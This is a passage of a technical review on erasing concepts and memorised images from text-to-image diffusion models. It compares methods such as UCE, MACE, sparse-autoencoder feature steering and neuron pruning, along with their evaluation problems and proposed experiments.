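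An experiment by Saha and colleagues shows that descriptive words can still affect a picture after an edit removes the object they describe. They asked edited models for pictures of an erased object with a particular attribute, next to another object. When the prompt was for a wooden bench and a bird, for example, the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35.01% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52.14% to 61.09% of the edited models' pictures. The edits suppressed the noun but not the descriptive words, and an indirect description consists almost entirely of such words.

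*EMMA* interprets its results as showing that erasing particular tokens is different from erasing their meaning, and recommends editing representations inside the model. That may well help with synonyms, but it would be less effective against prompts that describe a banana or a logo by its ordinary features, because removing those features would also damage many other pictures.

### What a classifier can miss

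All of these scores depend on how a classifier labels the edited pictures, and an edit can partly succeed. ESD's erasure of "parachute", for instance, sometimes removed the ribs of the canopy but left the parachute itself. A classifier might recognize a parachute in one such picture but not in another that differs only slightly. Similarly, if an edit weakens "truck" a little more than "lorry", the classifier may just fail to recognize the pictures for "truck" but still recognize those for "lorry". The edit would then appear to have missed "lorry" almost completely, even though it affected the two words to similar degrees.

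Tests for *EMMA* show how unreliable classifiers can be here. People labelled the objects in pictures from models that had undergone an erasure by MACE, UCE or ESD. The targets were a bicycle, a backpack, a cat and a fire hydrant, with 50 pictures for each target and method. Three automatic systems then listed the objects in the same pictures. The measure of agreement was the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

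P is the set of objects the system found, and G is the set people found. If people found a person and a backpack but the system found a person and a handbag, they agree on one of three objects, so J is 0.33.

Average agreement was between 0.965 and 1.000 on pictures from the unedited model. On pictures from the edited models, it fell to 0.678 for the best system and 0.507 for CLIP, which also supplied the scores for the MACE test. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of editing, because the edited models received both direct and indirect prompts while the unedited model received only direct ones. The index also penalises mistakes about any object in the picture, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP was wrong about the target.

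To rely less on CLIP, Saha and colleagues also used three vision-language models to check whether each object was present. For UCE, the scores for erased objects ranged from 28.72% to 30.08% across the four systems, and agreement was similarly close for the other methods. The four systems could still make the same mistakes, but a peculiarity of CLIP is unlikely to explain why erased objects still appeared in images generated from compound phrases.

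The MACE test has no such cross-check, but its main contrasts are large. If UCE and MACE were equally effective on trucks, CLIP would have to misclassify the images very differently after each edit to produce synonym scores of 50.00% and 9.38%. For the cat scores to be misleading, it would have to miss nearly all the cats that remained for three different words. Either error is possible in principle, especially if MACE leaves distorted objects that CLIP fails to recognise. A few hundred human judgements of the images would be enough to check.

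These tests cover a narrow range of models. The synonym scores come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues repeated their evaluation on versions 1.5 and 2.1 with similar results, but all three versions combine a U-Net with a CLIP text encoder. The gap between a target and its synonyms could be larger or smaller in FLUX.1.

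## Whether frequent concepts are harder to edit

The claim that common concepts resist editing rests partly on a small experiment by Fuchi and Takagi, which also compared layers of the text encoder. They erased each concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five passes through four training pictures, and generated new pictures after each pass. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared early, with the tower mostly gone after the second pass, or four training steps. The prompt "a banana on the table" kept producing bananas until the end of the fifth pass, after ten steps. They list "church" and "parachute" as failures.

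Fuchi and Takagi suggest that bananas were slow to disappear because the training data contain more common nouns than proper names, so the model's knowledge of common things is more deeply rooted. They suggest that erasing "church" failed because the word may cover a large region of the encoder's vector space. Presumably a small change to the encoder then moves the word's vector to another point that still produces churches. Both explanations are guesses, because they didn't count captions or measure the region.

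The test prompt for the banana edit contained "banana", the same word used to make the edit. The result therefore shows slow efficacy and does not directly measure generality to other wordings. A single representation that the model has learned very thoroughly could produce the same delay.

The church result is also doubtful. In an appendix, a classifier detected a church in 89 of 100 pictures before the erasure and in none after it. For parachutes, the count fell from 100 to 0. Only the classifier's top prediction counted, so a building that people would still call a church may have been classified as a monastery. This kind of mislabelling is less likely to explain the parachute result.

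The same appendix covers four other objects, all named by common nouns. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still found the target.

| Target | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbage truck | 86 | 85 | 72 | 46 | 8 |
| Golf ball | 100 | 92 | 45 | 26 | 15 |

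French horns disappeared at least as fast as Snoopy, so the difference between common nouns and proper names can't fully explain why some concepts are harder to remove. Frequency still might, if captions mention golf balls and garbage trucks much more often than French horns and tench. Visual variety is a poor explanation for the golf ball, which looks much the same in every photograph.

### Eleven methods and eighteen concepts

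In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) ran a broader comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing 18 concepts with each of 11 methods, including UCE, ESD, MACE and the method of Kumari and colleagues. For prompts that name the target, they scored each edit by comparing descriptions of the pictures before and after it. A picture gets zero if two vision models both still detect the target in it. A score of 0 means the target was in every picture, and a score above 0.9 means it was gone from almost all of them.

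All 11 methods scored above 0.9 on the four celebrities and the four items of copyrighted content, which included Pikachu and Iron Man. They did equally well on the tench, the gas pump and the golf ball. But only four methods scored above 0.9 on "cat", four on "frog" and two on "dog". ESD scored 0 on all three animals.

This fits the frequency hypothesis in part, since cats and dogs are surely more common in captions than tench. Donald Trump fits it less well, because every method erased him even though he must be among the people captions name most often. If his name is more frequent than "frog", frequency can't be the main reason frogs survived. The golf ball also fits poorly, because it was one of the slowest targets in the 2024 experiment and one of the easiest here.

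The choice of method matters at least as much as the concept. UCE scored 0.97 on "cat" but 0.19 on "dog", and the two words are unlikely to differ enough in frequency to explain the gap. Receler, which trains small parts added to the U-Net, scored about 0.96 on all three animals and did little damage to other concepts. So a common concept can be erased, at least for prompts that name it.

The prompts may also have affected the ranking. MACE scored only 0.19 on "cat", although it had almost eliminated cats in the test by Lu and colleagues. That test used a plain prompt, while Fuchi and Takagi had a language model write imaginative, even fantastical prompts. They also generated only five pictures per prompt, so the wording of one prompt could, by chance, make one animal look much harder to erase than another.

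The order of difficulty changes when prompts avoid the target's name. Every method removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, but seven of the 11 scored 0 when it only hinted at him, for instance with a "swirling starry night". Removal of "tench" held up well under both kinds of prompt. The difficulty with Van Gogh probably comes from his style's many well-known associations rather than from how often he is mentioned.

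### Controlled evidence from language models

Researchers who study language models have tested frequency more directly, because they can train small models from scratch and decide how often each fact appears. For *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people, with details such as their birthday, university and employer. They used these biographies to train four GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million weights. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest.

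After training, the models could complete almost every biography, and they correctly answered about 80% of questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues then used gradient ascent, as in the banana experiment, to make the models forget the answers to questions about either frequent or rare people. When the smallest model was made to forget employers, its accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when it had to complete a biography, it stayed about 20 percentage points more accurate for the frequent people than for the rare ones.

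The pattern was similar for other facts, larger models and a second unlearning method. It didn't hold for refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". After refusal training, the model still completed at least 98% of the biographies in both groups, so the training had hidden the facts without removing them.

This resembles an edit that works on one wording and misses another, since Krishnan and colleagues used questions to make the model unlearn facts and biographies to test it. Frequent facts were more likely to survive in the biographies. However, the researchers created the extra biographies by choosing new sentence templates for the same facts, from 50 templates for each detail. Frequent people therefore appeared both more often and in more wordings, and a study of synonyms would ideally separate these two possible causes.

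They also tested OLMo-7B, a much larger language model with a public training corpus called Dolma. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, appear within 200 tokens of each other. They then compared rare facts with frequent ones:

| Facts | Median count, rare | Median count, frequent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
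| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. In some cases its answers about frequent facts got worse, but it could still tell whether a proposed answer was true, with scores that stayed above 99%. The counts make this stronger evidence than a contrast between proper names and common nouns. But it still compares different facts, and variety again rises with frequency, since texts mention Paris in far more contexts than Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba.

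*LMEnt* (2025) reports a related result for edits that state a false fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The model was most likely to give the new answer when the subject and its original answer had rarely appeared together in training. How often the subject had appeared with the new answer mattered less.

### What carries over to image models

The language-model results are most relevant to edits that take small training steps, such as Fuchi and Takagi's updates to the text encoder or ESD. Many training examples may have pushed the weights towards the same association, and a few steps in the other direction may not undo it. This would explain why bananas took ten steps and the Eiffel Tower about four.

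The argument is weaker for methods that calculate new matrices, such as TIME and UCE, because their formulas have no term for how often a concept appeared in training. Frequency could still matter indirectly, by affecting the vectors or by making the U-Net respond to weaker traces of the concept. But there's no reason to expect that a concept with ten times as many captions would need an edit ten times as strong.

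The success criterion also differs. Krishnan and colleagues removed single facts, each with one right answer. Erasing "dog" requires removing every breed in every pose, while erasing Snoopy only requires the model to draw some other dog, which is roughly the result Fuchi and Takagi got. Even if an edit changed the vectors for "dog" and "Snoopy" by the same amount, Snoopy would disappear first.

Work on image classifiers offers a way to make the "large region" explanation measurable. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied how to remove the influence of 3,000 training pictures from a classifier. They measured how far the pictures to forget, S, are mixed up with those to retain, R:

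$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}(\phi_j - \mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_R - \mu)^2 + (\mu_S - \mu)^2\right]}$$

Here φ is the vector that the classifier assigns to a picture, μ_R and μ_S are the average vectors for the two sets, and μ is the average for all the pictures. The score is high when the sets are spread out and their centres are close together. Every method tested did worse on highly mixed sets than on well-separated ones. If the vectors for churches are widely scattered among those for castles and monasteries, erasing churches without damaging the others should also be difficult, however often captions mention churches. Nobody seems to have calculated such a score for Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

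Zhao and colleagues judged success by how closely the edited classifier matched one retrained without the 3,000 pictures. By this standard, typical pictures were easy for most methods to unlearn, because the retrained classifier could still label them correctly from similar examples. The edited classifier's accuracy on these pictures often stayed high, which would count as a failure if the aim were to stop it from recognising them. Common material can therefore count as easy or hard to erase, depending on the standard. Fuchi and Takagi also regard a retrained model as the ideal, but a model retrained without captions that mention bananas might still learn to draw them from pictures of fruit bowls.

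### Other explanations for the same pattern

Frequent concepts differ from rare ones in several ways that could each make an edit look weak:

- Common nouns often have more synonyms and narrower terms, whereas Pikachu has hardly any other name.
- They have more varied appearances. Four photographs can cover much of what the Eiffel Tower looks like but only a little of what dogs look like. With just two pictures, Fuchi and Takagi couldn't fully erase even the tower, and they concluded that the pictures need to be diverse.
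- They occur in more contexts. A prompt about a kitchen table may lead to a banana without the word.

Synonyms, varied appearances and varied contexts could each make a frequent concept hard to erase, but only synonyms have much to do with the model having several representations of it. Varied appearances and contexts could make erasure hard even when all the concept's names lead to the same internal state.

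### How to test the frequency hypothesis

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that relates how often a concept appears in image captions to how well it can be erased or edited, although a non-exhaustive search could have missed one. These frequencies are practical to measure. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) describes how to count every word and pair of words in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, in about four hours. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) estimated the frequencies of 4,029 concepts in the smaller LAION-400M.

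A small first study could compare such counts with existing erasure scores, such as those for the 79 objects that Saha and colleagues tested. It would have to handle ambiguous words like "crane" carefully, and a correlation wouldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of variety. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, LAION counts would describe the image network's training data but not the CLIP text encoder's, which aren't public.

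A decisive experiment would train a small text encoder and image network from scratch on invented objects with invented names. Frequency, the number of names and visual variety could then change one at a time:

| Group | Captioned pictures per object | Names per object | Range of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | Narrow |
| B | 10,000 | 1 | Narrow |
| C | 10,000 | 10, with 1,000 pictures each | Narrow |
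| D | 10,000 | 1 | Wide |

The pictures in group B should be new views from the same narrow range as in A, since repeating A's pictures ten times could make the model memorise them. Each group needs many randomly assigned objects, and the model has to draw all of them reliably before any edit. The researchers would then apply the same edit to one name of each object, at several strengths, and record when the object disappears and how the edit affects its other names.

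If frequency causes resistance, objects in group B should need a stronger edit than those in A. If variety is the cause, A and B should behave alike and D should be harder to edit. Group C tests the role of synonyms. If the edited name quickly stops working while the other nine still work, the number of names would explain the apparent resistance better than the number of pictures, and C's objects would be good places to look for separate representations inside the model.

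## Several internal features for one concept

Finding separate representations inside an image network requires dividing its activations into meaningful parts. Single neurons work poorly as these parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature would stand for one recognisable thing, but several features often respond to the same concept, which researchers call feature splitting.

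According to a forum account of an older image generator, one unit dimmed a lamp, while about 20 others controlled subtler effects of the lighting. Units with such different effects would be parts of one distributed representation rather than copies of it.

### Turning activations into features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. To choose where to place the autoencoder, they bypassed one cross-attention block at a time, a cruder test than causal tracing, and picked the block that damaged objects most when bypassed. Objects remained visible even without that block, so other blocks must also contribute to them.

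At each denoising step, the block outputs a vector of 1,280 numbers for each of 16 × 16 positions in the picture. Cywiński and Deja recorded these vectors at 50 steps for 81,600 short prompts, and treated each vector as a separate training example. The encoder turns a vector x into feature activations z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

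W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. The dictionary has 20,480 features, 16 times the length of x. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. During training, 32 is the average per vector, so detailed parts of a picture can use more. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions.

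The training loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, with a weight α of 1/32, trains features that have long been inactive to help with the reconstruction. Neither term refers to concepts, so training favors whichever dictionary best reconstructs the activations with few active features, whether it has one feature for cats or five.

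### Scoring features and reversing them

To find the features for a concept c, Cywiński and Deja compared pictures that contain it with pictures that don't. At each denoising step, feature i gets the score

$$\text{score}_i(c) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Here μ_i(c) is the feature's average activation with the concept, and μ_i(¬c) is its average activation without the concept. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation. A feature that accounts for 2% of the activation in pictures of cats and 0.5% in other pictures would score 0.015.

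To erase the concept, they pass the block's output through the autoencoder at every step. Wherever a selected feature's activation f_i is above its overall average, they replace it with

$$f_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu_i(c)\,f_i, \qquad \gamma_c < 0$$

This makes the feature's activation negative instead of just switching the feature off. If the activation is 0.8, the average for the concept is 0.5 and γ_c is −5, the new activation is −2, so the decoder subtracts the feature's direction from the picture's activations. The autoencoder for objects does not capture 18.1% of the variation in the activations. The method passes this remainder on unchanged, so traces of the concept could survive in it.

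A single feature at each step was enough to erase a style. A classifier no longer recognised the erased style in 96.76% of the pictures, while it still recognised 98.70% of the other styles and 98.10% of the objects. Erasing objects was harder. The classifier no longer recognised the erased object in 84.23% of the pictures, and it still recognised 90.05% of the other objects and 76.78% of the styles.

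The method used an average of 1.9 features per object. Cywiński and Deja's reported thresholds work out to one feature for eight objects, two for six and three for the remaining six. Cats, dogs and jellyfish needed one each, while flowers and butterflies needed three each. This doesn't fit the idea that common concepts have more features. But the thresholds came from tuning the erasure, so they show how many features were worth changing, not how many respond to the concept.

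Reversal also makes the count hard to interpret. If three features with partly overlapping directions each contribute to a cat, strongly reversing one could cancel the other two. The multiplier γ_c was −30 for cats and −1 for jellyfish, possibly because more of the cat was represented in features that the edit didn't change. The difference could also come from how strongly the selected features normally activate.

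A separate test suggests that these features depend more on the picture than on the words. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier on feature activations recorded while the model estimated noise without the prompt. Using only the few selected features, the classifier identified the object in most denoising steps. If these features respond to the half-finished picture, an intervention on them should work whether the prompt uses "car" or "automobile". A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen features also did clearly better than guessing, so information about an object is spread well beyond the selected features.

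The prompts give some further evidence that the intervention isn't tied to one word. The prompts for choosing features include a goldfish in a bowl and a Gothic cathedral, while the test prompts use the words "Fishes" and "Architectures". The edits still carried over, although "goldfish" isn't a synonym of "fish".

### Concentrating a concept in one feature

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEmnesia* that SAeUron splits single concepts across several features. For "Flowers", they found low scores spread fairly evenly over the dictionary, with a maximum of 0.0166. After they continued training with labels, one feature stood out with a score of 0.0404.

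By the score's definition, the best feature's share of all activation was 1.66 percentage points higher in pictures with flowers than in pictures without them before the extra training, and 4.04 points higher after it. A low score alone is weak evidence of splitting, because total activation also includes features for the background and style. Even a perfect flower feature would score low if flowers filled only a small part of each picture. The rise is more informative because it shows that a different dictionary can concentrate more of the response to flowers in one feature.

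Their method starts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and assigns each of the 70 objects and styles to its highest-scoring feature. It then continues training with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\left(L_{\text{assign}} + \eta L_{\text{corr}}\right) + \lambda L_1$$

For each concept in the picture, L_assign contains the term −log σ(v), where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. This term shrinks as the feature activates more strongly. L_corr penalises correlations between object features and style features, and L_1 penalises activation in general. The constants β, η and λ set the weights. The labels come directly from the prompts.

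This loss encourages one strong feature per concept but doesn't rule out others. Only the general penalty on activation discourages a second flower feature.

Cassano and colleagues report an average of 91.51% on the three object measures, 9.22 percentage points more than in their own run of SAeUron. The gain depends heavily on that run. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, list much better results for SAeUron alongside those of SAEParate, their own method:

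| Method and source of the figures | Target erased (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| SAeUron, run for SAEmnesia | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron, listed by Kim and colleagues | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAEParate | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.12 |

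SAEmnesia's advantage shrinks to about 1.6 points against the third row. It still erases more of the targets, but it keeps fewer of the other objects and styles. Its practical advantage is clearer because, with one feature per concept, only the strength needs tuning, which takes 7 trials instead of 210.

Nudity was hard to concentrate in a single feature. When Cassano and colleagues erased it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing one feature left 47 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 743 in the unedited model. Changing two features left nine. They link the need for two features to their training prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman". However, the multiplier also changed from −49 to −600, so the second feature may not account for all of the improvement. The two prompts also describe different concepts rather than one concept in two wordings.

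### Different concepts in the same feature

The opposite problem occurs when different concepts share a feature. Kim and colleagues found that erasing dogs in a cartoon style with SAeUron also damaged flowers in that style. The damage can accumulate. After they erased architecture, bears, birds, butterflies and cats one after another, the average score for everything they meant to keep fell from 97.91% to 4.96%.

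SAEParate adds a loss that separates concepts during the autoencoder's training. It first combines the feature activations from all positions in a picture, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention links the picture to the concept's name. For the resulting unit vectors u, the loss is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}\right]$$

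The average runs over pairs i and j with the same concept label, while k runs over the other examples in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar examples. The loss falls when two cat examples have similar features and rises when a cat example and a dog example have similar features. With SAEParate, the average score for everything that should have been kept was still 87.67% after the same five erasures.

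Kim and colleagues report that the overlap between the features selected for different objects fell to zero, although their method uses one to four features per object, 2.4 on average. So separating concepts doesn't require a single feature for each. A concept can also be split across several features and share some of them with another concept, for example if dogs use features A and B while cats use B and C. Concentrating each concept in fewer features doesn't necessarily end the sharing. Cats and dogs had the same top feature at ten denoising steps in both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia.

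These methods are less proven on newer models. In a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a diffusion transformer, SAEParate erased 71.7% of the targets and SAeUron 43.3%, but SAEParate kept fewer of the other objects (60.3% against 70.8%). Kim and colleagues warn that the text tokens in such a model can bring a concept back into the image after the intervention.

### Detecting a concept without steering

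A feature can reliably indicate that a concept is present and still be a poor tool for removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports the activations that result from reversing features. With SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of the activation values fell outside their range before the intervention. A vision-language model detected visual artifacts in 57% of SAeUron's edited pictures, compared with 2% of the unedited model's pictures.

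Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to locate the object. They marked every position where a selected feature was above its average, added the neighbouring positions, and replaced the activations there with copies from unmarked positions in the same picture. The artifact rate fell to 16.3% with SAeUron's features and from 49.8% to 15.5% with SAEmnesia's. When people checked 150 pictures, they found artifacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia pictures and 10.0% of those with replacement. The automatic judge had missed many artifacts but ranked the methods in the same order.

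Erasure was nearly as effective as before with SAeUron's features, at 85.37% compared with 87.16%. This supports the idea that the features detect objects reliably. It also weakens the evidence from steering, since a classifier can fail to recognise a horse because the horse is gone or because the whole image is damaged. When reversing a feature removes a concept, the feature may have represented the concept, or the intervention may have disrupted image generation as a whole.

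Without the neighbouring positions, erasure with SAeUron's features fell to 49.12%. Enough information to generate the object must have remained at positions where the selected features gave no signal, or later layers restored it from the prompt.

### Early and late denoising steps

The features for a concept also change as the picture forms. Cywiński and Deja scored features separately at each step and found more high-scoring features in early steps than in later ones. Their classifier became better at recognising styles from about the 30th of 100 steps, which they take as a sign that style features emerge later than object features.

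The overlap between cats and dogs suggests a similar change. If each animal had kept the same top feature throughout, the two would have shared it at every step or at none. They shared one at only ten steps, so the top feature for at least one animal must have changed. The different top features could be successive stages of a single representation, with one feature for a rough animal shape and another for a finished cat. If so, combining all the steps in one count would make these stages look like parallel representations.

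The effect of an intervention also seems to depend on the denoising step. In their SAEmnesia examples, Cassano and colleagues reversed features only in the last 25 steps, which they say reduces artifacts, and the target objects still disappeared. Early interventions may cause more unintended changes because the features are less precise then. In *Look But Don't Touch*, the marked positions were scattered at first and later concentrated on the object. But the evidence for late intervention consists of example images, without scores comparing early and late interventions of equal strength.

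### Whether the model or the dictionary splits the concept

Feature splitting may come from the autoencoder rather than the image network. A larger dictionary has room for more specialised features, and the training loss favours those that improve the reconstruction. One of SAeUron's features for rabbits, for example, responds mainly to their faces and ears. A dictionary could have one feature for a rabbit's face and another for its fur even if the image network represents the rabbit as a whole.

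The results so far largely support this objection. SAEmnesia and SAEParate changed how features respond to concepts without changing any weights in the image network. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues replaced SAeUron's training objective with one that makes parts of the dictionary work at different levels of detail, and erasure rose from 58.14% to 81.18%. All three methods use 20,480 features for objects, so these comparisons show that training has an effect but don't measure the effect of dictionary size.

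Conversely, a dictionary that concentrates flowers in one feature doesn't prove that the network has a single representation of flowers. An encoder trained with labels can learn to activate the same feature for two different internal states. SAEParate's encoder is especially able to do this because it has an extra nonlinear layer. When Kim and colleagues made that layer linear, erasure fell from 95.20% to 74.02%, so some of the order in its features comes from the encoder's own computation.

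To test whether the dictionary or the image network causes the division into several features, researchers could train dictionaries of about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 features on the same network's activations, using several random starting points for each size and no concept labels. If larger dictionaries keep producing more features for "car", and the divisions differ from one run to the next, the dictionary is the likely cause. If the same division recurs at every size, it more likely reflects the network.

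Researchers would then need to check the result without a dictionary. They could take the difference between the average activations for prompts with "car" and for prompts with other vehicles, then remove that direction from the network's activations. If "car" and "automobile" share a representation, cars should disappear about as often for both words. If cars disappeared only for "car", and removing a direction estimated from "automobile" made them disappear only for "automobile", separate representations would be the better explanation.

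### Comparing two synonyms

None of the experiments described here compares the features that two synonyms activate. Kim and colleagues came closest when they tested reworded prompts for combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style. They changed the sentence template, replaced object names with synonyms and described the styles in ordinary language. The share of targets erased fell from 86.2% to 81.3%, while the scores for content meant to be kept hardly changed.

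The erasure mostly carried over to the reworded prompts, but not completely. The test combines three kinds of rewording, so the synonyms may have caused all of the drop or none of it. It also scores finished pictures, so a target that still appears after rewording could have activated other features or activated the same ones too weakly to trigger the intervention.

Researchers could compare "car" and "automobile" directly using an existing autoencoder. They would generate pictures from "a photo of a car" and "a photo of an automobile" with the same starting noise, record the active features at every step, and measure how much the two sets overlap. "Truck" would serve as a control, and a second batch of "car" pictures would show how much the features vary by chance. They could also include "an old car" in case "automobile" produces older cars. If "car" and "automobile" differed at early steps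 but later matched as closely as the two batches of "car", that would mean their representations converge during generation.

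## What remains in the network after an edit

After an edit, a model may no longer draw a concept from any ordinary wording but still draw it from some other input. This remaining ability is its residual knowledge of the concept. The model would have residual knowledge if it had two representations of the concept and the edit removed only one, but also if it had a single representation and the edit only blocked the usual route to it.

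It is hard to tell what remains of a concept like "car" after an edit, because no single picture counts as the right one. Memorised training images are easier to study. Given the original caption, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from, so researchers can check whether an edit has removed such an image by comparing the output with one known picture.

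### The case for a small location

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons behind this copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 captions known to cause it. They searched the cross-attention value layers in the first half and the middle of the U-Net. For neuron i and caption y, they calculated how unusual the activation was:

$$z_i(y) = \frac{a_i(y) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

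Here a_i(y) is the average size of the neuron's activation over the caption's tokens, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary captions. The team switched off the neurons with the most unusual activations, lowering the cut-off until the copying stopped. They then switched neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, leaving off only those that had to be off to prevent the copying.

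For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of selected neurons was four. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the typical similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09 (1 is a perfect match). Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80.

Hintersdorf and colleagues caution that these neurons only trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Two neurons accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so each seems to respond to a kind of picture. The trigger depended closely on the caption's wording, since adding four random tokens also lowered the similarity to 0.09 without any change to the model.

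Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net instead. They scored each weight by its size and the strength of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

Chavhan and colleagues scored each weight using its value and the activations of its input for a set of memorised captions. For each output, they took the 1% of weights with the highest scores and kept those that also scored higher than with an empty prompt. This method selected largely the same weights for each of ten sets of ten captions. Setting the weights from any one set to zero also reduced copying for captions outside that set. They conclude that memorised images share a compact location in the network.

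They also fine-tuned the model on data in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An automatic search for copied images then found nine candidates, eight of which were real copies. After pruning (setting the selected weights to zero), the same search found no candidates.

Some overlap between the ten sets is expected, because W_ij is the same for every set and large weights tend to score highly whatever the captions are. The selection may also include weights that respond to any text, since the comparison was with an empty prompt. Repeating the selection with ten sets of ordinary captions would have shown how much of the overlap is related to memorisation.

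### One image from scattered inputs

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), co-written by *Finding NeMo*'s two lead researchers, challenges the earlier paper's main assumption. It tested whether pruning removes an image or only breaks its link to the caption. The team searched automatically for text embeddings that would make a pruned model reproduce a known training image, whether or not those embeddings corresponded to any words. An image counted as recovered if at least one of ten generated pictures had a similarity to it above 0.7.

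| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recovered with the caption (%) | Recovered with the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, memorised images | 98 | Not reported |
| Unedited, other training images | 0 | 0 |
| After NeMo's pruning | 20 | 99 |
| After feed-forward pruning | 0 | 72 |

The second row is an essential control, because a long enough search might make a model draw almost anything. Within the team's limit, the search reproduced none of the ordinary images in this test and 2% in another. Reproducing an arbitrary image took more than ten times as many steps. The pruned model must therefore have kept something from the recovered images that it didn't have for ordinary ones. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the search recovered 100% after NeMo's pruning and 53% after feed-forward pruning.

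Kowalczuk and colleagues then gathered three kinds of evidence against the idea that memorisation is confined to a small location. First, they started the search for one memorised image from 100 random points in the text embedding space. All 100 runs reproduced the image, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points.

Next, they compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced from the same starting noise. They expected these activations to be more alike than those for the captions of 100 different memorised images. In the value layers, the average distances between activations were about the same for both sets, and in the feed-forward layers, the activations for the single image were only slightly more alike.

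The design of the experiment makes this result likely for the value layers, because values come directly from the text embeddings, and embeddings that are far apart usually give values that are far apart. The measurements also cover only the first denoising step, and the activations may converge in later steps. Even a large distance doesn't rule out a common component that produces the image, like the shared part c in the earlier formula for "car" and "automobile".

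In a third comparison, Kowalczuk and colleagues measured how much the weights selected by each pruning method overlapped for two embeddings of the same image. They divided the number of weights in both selections by the number in at least one. For feed-forward pruning, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, and above 0.8 in the other layers. However, NeMo found no neurons in three of the seven layers, which counted as perfect agreement.

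These figures are consistent with the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even 0.5 is roughly a hundred times what we would expect by chance. But selections for the same image agreed about as well as selections for different images, so the methods find weights that matter for copying in general without identifying where a particular image is stored.

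### A more thorough removal

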